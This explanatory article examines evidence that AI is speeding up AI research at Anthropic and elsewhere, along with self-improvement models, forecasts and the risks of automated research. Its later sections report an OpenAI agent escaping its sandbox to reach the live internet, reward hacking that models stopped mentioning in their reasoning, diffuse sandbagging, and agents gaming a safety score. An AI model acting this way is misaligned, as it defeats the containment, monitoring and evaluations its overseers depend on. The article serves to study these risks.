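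The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider would need these to separate the effect of better methods from other causes. Even with them, the cause might not be clear, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause, which is a fair description of the public version.

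Even if the 80% is right, it needs converting before it gives a progress speed-up. If the pace is now 2.0 times the old one, the acceleration is 1.0, and AI accounts for 0.8 of it. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2, so AI multiplies it by 2.0 ÷ 1.2 = 1.67. The table applies the same calculation to the range of METR's estimates, and shows what happens if AI causes only half of the acceleration:

| Current pace compared with the old one | Progress speed-up if 80% is due to AI | Progress speed-up if 50% is due to AI |
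|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.3× | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| 1.4× | 1.3× | 1.2× |
| 2.0× | 1.7× | 1.3× |
| 3.0× | 2.1× | 1.5× |

Tadepalli argues that the share is below 50%, because METR's figure leaves out the growth in computing power for experiments. If AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong incentive to give them more chips to test their ideas on. Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. If labour and this computing power grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the growth in research output on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

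Whether those chips count as a separate cause depends on why Anthropic bought them. If it bought them because AI had made its researchers faster, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration. If it would have bought them anyway, Tadepalli's lower share is the better estimate. METR's public statement about training compute doesn't settle this, because experiments use separate compute.

The attribution can also be checked against researcher uplift. Cotra starts from a doubling of overall progress, which would require research on methods to go about two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the uplift has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes increasing work. Anthropic staff informally report an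 uplift of about twelve times from their internal models.

Those reports are much higher than estimates from earlier in 2026, which mostly ranged from about 1.5 to 4. Newer models could explain some of the difference, but people are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. The required uplift is lower if AI causes only 80% of the acceleration. With Greenblatt's weights, a progress speed-up of 1.67 requires an uplift of about 3.5, without accounting for discoveries getting harder. An uplift of 2 would give a speed-up of about 1.3, so something else would have to explain most of the doubling.

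The conclusion surprised some people who know the subject well. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The team's change of mind is modest evidence that the report's redacted data are persuasive. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, calls the conclusion the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Mowshowitz was not surprised. He notes that people inside the companies had been saying the same thing for some time, and that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier.

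### Could something else explain it?

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, offers the most specific alternative explanation. Progress on the ECI had accelerated once before. Epoch AI dates that break to April 2024, when the best score began rising 90% faster, and links it to reasoning models and the reinforcement learning that produces them. According to nostalgebraist, the acceleration was at OpenAI, and Anthropic's models showed no break until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

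Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 break, because agents were not good enough then. If reinforcement learning could double OpenAI's pace without them, it could presumably do the same for Anthropic. But Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by February 2025, so this explanation works only if the large-scale version of the training came well after the first version.

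If Anthropic were only catching up, a trend across all developers should show little acceleration after the break that Epoch AI found. METR's combined estimate, whose baseline period falls almost entirely after that break, was 1.4. This suggests that catching up may explain part of Anthropic's 1.9 but not all of it. The evidence is weak because METR's estimates varied so much with the choice of analysis.

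The AI industry can appear to accelerate when a faster-growing company takes the lead, even if no company is accelerating. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. The same effect could distort a trend drawn through the best model from any company, but not METR's figure of 1.9, which compares Anthropic with itself.

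New training methods can also produce a temporary acceleration because they start out using little computing power. Suppose a company uses 99 units of computing power for pretraining and 1 for reinforcement learning. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 100 to 109, and another tenfold increase raises it to 199. The first increase could bring large gains while adding only 9% to the total. After the second, reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than total computing power. Popst, in a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that companies are in the middle of such a scale-up, and that the acceleration in the ECI began at least 18 months before coding tools helped researchers.

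The first step of that ramp would barely increase total training compute, so METR's confidence about total compute is not enough to rule out this explanation. But METR saw the figures for each kind of training separately and could have checked. If the explanation is right, progress should also slow down again. *METR Time Horizons*, an article on METR's Time Horizon 1.1, predicted that this would happen in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of computing budgets. Anthropic's scores were still rising at the faster pace in October 2026. If they keep doing so after reinforcement learning has stopped growing faster than the rest of the budget, the explanation will be hard to defend.

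Larger models seem a less likely explanation for the acceleration. A jump in size could explain why Mythos Preview scored so far above the line when Opus 4.7 did not. But larger models usually need more training compute, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

Tuning models to benchmarks could raise scores without an equal gain in ability. Anthropic chooses the benchmarks in the AECI, and METR notes that they are increasingly saturated. Anthropic's choice can't fully explain the late-2025 break, because nostalgebraist finds the same break in Epoch AI's public index. But companies train their models on the kinds of task found in public benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, which has unusual conditions that companies have trained for less, shows no acceleration.

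### Has the rate of discovery changed?

If AI is speeding up research, discoveries should be arriving faster outside AI companies too. In *How much has discovery accelerated?*, published in August, Cunningham and Rush (2026) of METR used public records from computer security, mathematics and algorithms to check whether the rate of discovery rose around January 2026. The study doesn't rely on benchmarks or surveys, but AI agents collected the data, and the authors warn that mistakes probably remain.

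Reports of security vulnerabilities accelerated sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 reported vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026, and AI demonstrably found 18 of the 39. Firefox had 210 in 2025 and 342 by early August 2026. The number of more serious vulnerabilities generally rose less. In the first half of 2026, one database recorded 45% more vulnerabilities than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers had exploited. Attackers often exploit a vulnerability months or years after it is disclosed, so the second figure may still catch up.

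In mathematics, monthly submissions of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 to 743. The number of papers is a poor measure of their value, so Cunningham and Rush also checked established lists of open problems and found that AI had helped solve three in 2026. They considered this weak evidence of acceleration, and their count ends in August.

Algorithms are the closest of these fields to AI research, and the authors found no clear acceleration there. They followed seven long-running efforts to make software or methods more efficient, including the NanoGPT speedrun. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, had gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 and was still improving at about that rate. Developers credited a language model with only one of its changes, which made the program 0.6% faster. In a contest to train an image classifier quickly,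 an AI system cut the record time by about 23%, which was not an unusually large improvement for that contest.

This puzzled Cunningham and Rush, because researchers had already shown that models could beat the best known results on optimisation problems at little cost. One possible reason is that companies have spent heavily on using AI to find vulnerabilities. Another is that some AI contributions went uncredited. For example, people may have used AI without saying so to lower the NanoGPT record, which has fallen steadily since September 2025 after eight months of little progress.

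AI companies may also be keeping their best discoveries to themselves. OpenAI has disclosed one example, in which GPT-5.6 Sol ran a training process whose results made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Outsiders may also have less capable AI help. Anthropic deliberately limited how well its public model Fable 5 can assist with building frontier language models, including pretraining and the systems that spread training across many chips.

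## When would self-improvement sustain itself?

METR thinks Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast as before, but this may be a one-time speedup. Suppose the score of a company's best model on a capability index used to rise 14 points a year and now rises 28. If the yearly gain stays at 28 points, AI has sped up progress only once. If the gain grows to 40 points the next year and 60 the year after, progress is accelerating.

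Companies also keep adding chips and staff, which would speed up progress even if AI contributed nothing. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore call the acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up after those inputs stopped growing. Full automation doesn't guarantee this, because improvements may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

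### Two competing effects

The usual model comes from the economics of innovation. Better software increases research effort, because the same chips can run more AI researchers. But new ideas get harder to find, because researchers tend to find the easy ones first.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the pair finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows down. The threshold is four papers, twice as many as before, because the pair would again need two months.

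In symbols, let *S* be the level of software and *E* the research effort going into it. Software grows at the rate

*g* = *k* × *E*^*λ* × *S*^(−*β*)

where *k* is a constant, *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *λ* measures how well researchers work in parallel. If *λ* is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work. The ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. If effort doubled every two years and software doubled every year, *r* would be 2.

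Once AI does all the research using a fixed stock of chips, effort is proportional to software. Substituting *S* for *E* makes the growth rate proportional to *S*^(*λ* − *β*). Growth therefore accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

In the simplest case, research output is proportional to effort, so *λ* is 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. That factor is 0.87 for *r* = 1.25 and 1.35 for *r* = 0.7. If the first doubling takes 100 days, the next three go like this:

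| Doubling of software | Time if *r* = 1.25 | Time if *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---:|---:|
| First | 100 days | 100 days |
| Second | 87 days | 135 days |
| Third | 76 days | 181 days |
| Fourth | 66 days | 244 days |
| Total for a sixteenfold gain | 329 days | 660 days |

Taken literally, the middle column implies infinitely many doublings within about 773 days. This is impossible, so *r* must eventually fall as software approaches the best that the chips can physically run, though nobody knows how far away that limit is.

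Software could still improve quickly even if progress was slowing. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling took a month and *r* was 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. They think this roughly matches the pace of all AI progress when they wrote, including hardware growth, but it would start from systems that could already automate AI research.

The model leaves out much, including duplicated work and training time. Duplicated work brings both columns closer to a constant pace. If *λ* were 0.5 and *r* stayed the same, the factors would be 0.93 and 1.16. Eth and Davidson point out that efficiency gains can shorten training runs, though a company that uses the gains this way has less left for improving the model. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months.

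AI may also improve only some parts of the software, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to produce growth spurts. For example, if the programs that run on a company's chips are already 50% efficient, agents can at most double the programs' speed. Further progress then depends on parts where agents may help less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes software that lets a company run more AI researchers from software that lets those researchers take over tasks only people could do before. Running more AI researchers helps little while people still have to do some essential task.

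One omission makes acceleration more likely. The model holds hardware fixed, but better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data.

### What is *r*?

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson report Epoch AI's central estimates: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Image recognition is probably the closest to modern AI, but its estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so progress could either slow down or speed up. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson called the evidence on it "pretty borderline".

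These estimates cover only efficiency, mostly in training. Eth and Davidson raise their estimate to between 1 and 4 to account for better fine-tuning, better harnesses and new capabilities. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power grew throughout the period the data cover and may account for many of the discoveries. At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, while at 2 it takes 0.71 times as long.

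They put the chance of a self-sustaining software acceleration at 30 to 60%, assuming that AI has fully automated the research, hardware stays constant and society doesn't intervene. A follow-up by Davidson and Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, draws heavily on the same estimates, so it isn't an independent check on *r*.

Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They then drop the assumption that doubling the software doubles research effort, and estimate the effect in two steps:

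1. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.
2. For research effort to grow fast enough, each point must add at least 15% to it.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If Anthropic's staff now get four times as much done, as they reported in the company's survey, each point has raised their output by about 9%. At that rate, doubling the software raises research effort by just under half, which is not enough to keep progress accelerating.

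This result could easily be wrong in either direction. The fourfold uplift is probably too high, and it applies only to human labour. If labour has an exponent of 0.55, as in Greenblatt's formula, the 9% falls to about 5%. But 9% is also an average over more than a year of models. If the whole gain came from the last eight points, each of those points added about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. They also cite an estimate that software efficiency, counting every stage of development, improves tenfold a year. With that figure and no other changes, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and Anthropic would already be past it.

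The calculation is more useful for identifying what to measure than for deciding whether self-improvement would sustain itself. In a July note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

Davidson considers the need for compute-heavy experiments the strongest objection to a runaway acceleration, though not a decisive one. If an AI company's workforce grew a thousandfold while its supply of chips stayed the same, the extra researchers could design better experiments, but they couldn't run a thousand times as many of the same size.

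How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If companies responded by using much more of it per employee, the two should be good substitutes.

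Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between labour and raw computing power, which means that labour can replace computing power quite easily. But experiments may have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of nearly frontier size instead of raw computing power, the elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

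The two results have opposite implications:

- **Above 1,** labour can replace enough computing power for progress to accelerate whenever *r* is above 1.
- **At exactly 1,** *r* has to be higher. It must exceed 1 divided by labour's exponent, which is about 1.8 for an exponent of 0.55. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests an exponent of 0.7, based on labour's share of spending on research in general, and this would lower the bar to about 1.4.
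- **Below 1,** the fixed supply of experiments eventually caps research effort. Acceleration can then continue only if ideas get *easier* to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because there are only 27 observations and the companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that companies always used a third as much for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took 90% of research and development computing and final training runs 10%. Assuming a fixed ratio especially weakens Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed.

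Researchers can make more progress with the same chips. Eth and Davidson suggest catching bugs before an experiment starts, stopping it as soon as the answer is clear, and working on harnesses and prompts, which takes little computing power. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, although this helps less if the experiments have to get bigger.

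The best evidence on the other side is that many past improvements in training methods worked mainly at large scale. If this is true in general, better methods will stop helping once companies stop increasing the size of their training runs. Another possible explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for different methods and find them. Historical data can't easily separate these explanations because the supply has never stopped growing.

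An experiment could show whether labour or computing power limits research progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies randomly give some teams more labour and others more computing power, and compare what they achieve. Using agents as the extra labour would make this cheaper. Asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both would be cheaper still. If doubling the researchers alone achieves almost nothing, computing power is the bottleneck.

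### Forecasts of full automation

The earliest dates come from extending recent trends, which would lead to near-full automation by the end of 2027 if they continued. Anthropic wrote in June that in 2027 AI could do tasks that take a person weeks. If the time horizon doubled every four months from Mythos Preview's 16 hours in April 2026, it would reach about 512 hours by December 2027, or three months of full-time work. Hyperdimensional predicted in February that the effective workforce of each leading company would grow to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, almost all of it AI.

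It may not be, because a time horizon measures success on well-specified tasks. By Anthropic's index, none of its research was fully autonomous in August 2026. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from November 2025, predicted that Anthropic's forecast of artificial general intelligence would be clearly wrong by mid-2027. It expected that by early 2027 AI would make research engineering about twice as fast and usually succeed at tasks that take an engineer new to them a full day. Models reached that task length on METR's tests by February 2026, so sceptics can also be wrong, by expecting slower progress than occurs.

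Most other forecasts give later dates, but for different milestones. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a 60% chance in May 2026 that AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. A model by Thomas Kwa of METR, published in February, predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032.

AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when coding will be fully automated, meaning that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put this three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because its forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. About three months later, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland made a similar change.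 Even if these forecasts are right, people might still be choosing the experiments in 2028.

AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview, treats the growth of effective compute as a separate forecasting question from time horizons. Effective compute combines physical computing power with software efficiency. If chips are the bottleneck, growth in effective compute should slow whenever growth in a company's chip supply does, however long its agents' time horizons have become. If software efficiency improves fast enough to compensate, chips are a weaker bottleneck than they appear.

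METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters (people with excellent records on general questions) in August 2025. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast for two years before 2029. The median was 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. When asked to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%. Supposing that AI had won at RE-Bench's day-long tasks would have changed either group's estimates little, since many participants already expected it. This small survey suggests that the best evidence for the fast extrapolations would be success on month-long projects with no answer key. The participants had not yet seen agents work for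 days on a research problem.

### Limits outside the laboratory

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They expect AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes an earlier version of the argument, in which Narayanan and Kapoor treat inventing a technology, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them as separate steps. A new language model, for example, is only an invention until organisations such as law firms have reorganised their work around it.

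This position is compatible with an *r* above 1. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress could accelerate in the narrow abilities that improve algorithms while broader, economically useful abilities lag behind. In a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

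Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If that gap keeps growing, and productivity outside AI companies barely rises while benchmark scores climb rapidly, they will look right. Rapid gains on open-ended work, followed within a year or two by large gains in ordinary firms, would be strong evidence against them. Slow adoption alone is weaker evidence about research inside AI companies, which can change their procedures much faster than a hospital can.

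Anthropic describes three possible futures without giving their probabilities. In one, progress stalls, because research judgement doesn't improve with scale or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, since none of the abilities it measures has levelled off. A lasting slowdown across several capability indexes would be evidence of a stall, especially if spending on computing power kept rising.

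In another scenario, AI does most of the development while people set directions and judge results. Anthropic thinks this is the most likely scenario on current evidence. A company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or more, but the tasks left to people would limit its pace, as Amdahl's law implies. If this were happening, the share of work led by AI would grow, almost no work would be fully autonomous, and queues for human review would get longer.

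In the last, AI systems design their own successors, and the pace depends on the supply of computing power and how quickly the systems find ways to use it more efficiently. A successor built without human direction would be evidence of this if it outperformed one built by a team of people and AI systems with the same chips. That still wouldn't show that progress would keep accelerating. To find out, a company would have to record how long each doubling of software efficiency took and how many chips and people it had added in the meantime.

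## What are the dangers when models build their successors?

Automation can be dangerous long before a model builds its successor unaided. Progress could outpace safeguards, staff could lose track of the work, one model's faults could pass to the next, and a few people could gain control of a company's research. No single measure of autonomy covers all of these dangers.

### Abilities that arrive before the safeguards

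Suppose a defence against AI-assisted cyberattacks takes a year to build. If the best models gain 14 points a year on a capability index, the finished defence has to cope with models 14 points better than when work on it began. At 28 points a year, the improvement is twice as large. Laws can take much longer than a year to pass, and Chan and colleagues warn that rushed governments may pass restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce.

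This danger depends on the overall pace of progress, whatever its cause. The progress speed-up matters mainly for judging whether that pace will keep rising.

The danger also depends on the order in which models gain abilities. In an example from Chan and colleagues, defenders would benefit from faster progress if automated research made models good at predicting attacks before it made them good at helping attackers.

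In cybersecurity, the ability to attack has sometimes come before the ability to defend. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a project to secure important systems. Defenders now struggle to patch vulnerabilities as fast as AI finds them, and an attacker with a similar model could find the same ones before they are patched.

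OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) cites early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber ability. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

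Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on security, Anthropic for eleven months overlooked a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological risks. If models improve twice as fast, a gap that lasts eleven months spans as much progress as 22 months used to.

These cases are good evidence that models can gain abilities before safeguards are ready, but they do little to show that automated research is the cause, since models also improved quickly when people did most of the work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. METR thinks Anthropic has probably doubled its pace, but it agreed that automated research with Anthropic's July models posed a low catastrophic risk.

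### Work that people approve without following it

Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. The most relevant measures are the share of decisions AI makes and the amount of work people have time to review.

Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines of code a day, and a colleague read all of them. With AI, the engineer now produces 800 lines a day, and the colleague manages to read 200. The colleague reads twice as much as before, but three quarters of the engineer's code goes unread. A mistake in the unread code may not matter much if that code draws a dashboard, but if it scores a safety test, the mistake could lead the company to release a dangerous model.

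Research decisions can be harder to review than code because the reviewer needs to know what else the researcher could have tried. Chan and colleagues add that automated research might use unfamiliar mathematics, and that people who stop doing hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot errors. One Anthropic employee says that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". That is one person's experience, but Anthropic's bottleneck in code review suggests the problem is wider.

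AI can do some of the reviewing. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is an improvement. But the estimate covers only product bugs. Subtle research errors may be harder to catch, and Claude may miss its own mistakes.

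Automation could make other parts of oversight easier, because agents leave detailed logs and companies can monitor them constantly, which human employees would not accept. Chan and colleagues compare automation with high-level programming languages, which let people create complex programs that behave roughly as intended without writing each machine instruction. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the software that translates those languages follows fixed rules, whereas an agent can interpret the same request differently each time.

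### Faults that pass to the next model

A model that writes training examples, grades answers or designs tests influences what its successor learns. A fault in one of these steps can reach the successor even if people do everything else. The danger therefore depends largely on which steps the model controls and whether anyone checks them independently.

A small error in training can change what a model discloses. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before answering. Developers read it partly to catch reward hacking, and OpenAI found in *CoT Monitoring* (2025) that this works much better than looking only at a model's actions and outputs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The penalty could train the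 model to stop mentioning shortcuts, whether or not it stopped taking them.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's safety report. Over the course of training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone who tracked hacking by counting those words would have thought it had fallen by more than half. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the model hacked 100 tasks at the start and 126 at the end, the number of unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46.

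In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it. However, Google studied one small run that was not part of any released model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

Anthropic has made similar mistakes to Google's. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August disclosures, lists several cases in which the company exposed a model's reasoning to grading. It also describes a production run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions.

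These accidents show that a training error can change a model's behaviour and make the change harder to see, though none of them involved a model passing its own aims to a successor. If agents ran more of the training process, they might catch such errors sooner or introduce more of them in changes that nobody reads.

A model with unwanted aims could also sabotage its successor's training or the research meant to make that successor safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks. Anthropic argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Such sabotage would be hard to distinguish from ordinary mistakes, so a lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring.

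Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors. Suppose a model misbehaves on one task in 1,000 and each new generation misbehaves 50% more often than the last. After ten generations, the rate would be about one in 17. If each generation instead misbehaved a third less often, the rate would fall to about one in 58,000. Anthropic isn't sure that people could build the tools needed to tell whether misbehavior was rising or falling.

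A company can't rely on the model alone to detect the trend, because a faulty model may also judge poorly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* includes a review by Claude of the misalignment assessment. Such a review can help find gaps in the argument, but it is weak evidence that Claude is safe.

### Fewer people who can object

A company that employs thousands of researchers needs their cooperation. If its executives wanted to hide a failed safety test, some of those researchers might refuse to help or might tell the public. If the company instead had 50 researchers and a huge number of AI agents, far fewer people would know about the test. Chan and colleagues warn that a handful of people could decide whether to develop and release dangerous abilities, with few checks from inside or outside the company.

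The number of people who understand and can challenge an important decision is the measure to watch. Automating a large share of work reduces that number only if the company hires fewer people or gives them less access. A company could automate 90% of its current work and keep all its staff by taking on more projects.

The evidence for this danger is the weakest of the four. One Anthropic employee says small favours between colleagues, such as help with a script, used to create "a little mutual awareness", and that people lose this when they ask Claude instead. Falling attendance at OpenAI's office hours may have the same effect. People who rarely ask each other for help have fewer chances to find out what others are building, but neither example shows that executives have taken advantage of this.

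### Why METR thought the risk was low

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

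If a model is safe only because it could not carry out a harmful plan, that safety argument gets weaker as models improve. A more capable successor needs a new argument, and faster progress leaves less time to find one. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may already have stronger hidden abilities and recognise tests more often than it believes.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public version would probably be too confident in that monitoring.

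More access would not solve every problem. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to pass it.

### Using the same agents for safety

Automation can speed up safety research as well as other AI research. In Anthropic's supervision study, agents scored far higher than two researchers on a safety problem, but some agents gamed the score, and the one method tested in production brought no clear gain. Automation also frees people to spend more time on oversight, unless their employer gives them other work. Anthropic raises the possibility that future models will solve alignment problems that people have not, or be wise enough to halt development if they can't solve them.

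Safety research may still fall behind because its results are often harder to measure. Suppose a new generation of models and its safeguards each take a year to develop. If AI then doubles the speed of model development but makes safety work only 1.5 times as fast, the models take six months and the safeguards eight. Safety work would fall two months further behind with each generation, even though it is faster than before.

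A company can prevent this by moving people and chips to safety work or by delaying the next model. While automation is partial, people still make those choices. Google found that people remain involved in its AI research even where AI has automated parts of it. OpenAI's pause in August shows that people can stop the work when they see a problem, but their authority helps much less if they miss it.

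### Why the automation share is a poor guide to risk

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI was training an agent on a search task that used a stored copy of the web. The agent got around the restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had verified that the gap in its restrictions was fixed and done more security testing.

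The agent was practising a task, not helping to build another model, so it added nothing to OpenAI's automation share. The agent's access made the incident serious. OpenAI's safety case, its structured argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that OpenAI has ended live internet access during frontier training after a series of incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds that the company's strongest models now continually test the containment, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning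 run continues, but concedes that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

A model can also be risky while doing very little of the work of building its successor. Suppose AI accounts for 2% of the hours worked at a company, but it grades answers for safety training. If it grades ten million answers and wrongly approves 1% of them, the next model learns from 100,000 bad examples.

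At another company, AI might write 95% of the code and run most of the experiments. Most mistakes will only waste time and computing power if the agents work in a secure environment and can't change the tests, and if people choose what to train and independently evaluate the result. Letting the agents edit the tests would make the company much riskier but hardly change how much of its work is automated.

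## Where do companies' safety rules draw the line?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that lists the AI abilities they consider dangerous and sets out what the company will do when a model reaches them. All three policies cover the automation of AI research. Their thresholds depend on whether AI could do a particular job or has sped up progress by a particular amount. None of them uses the share of work that AI does, such as the 80% of Anthropic's code that Claude writes.

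### Jobs and rates

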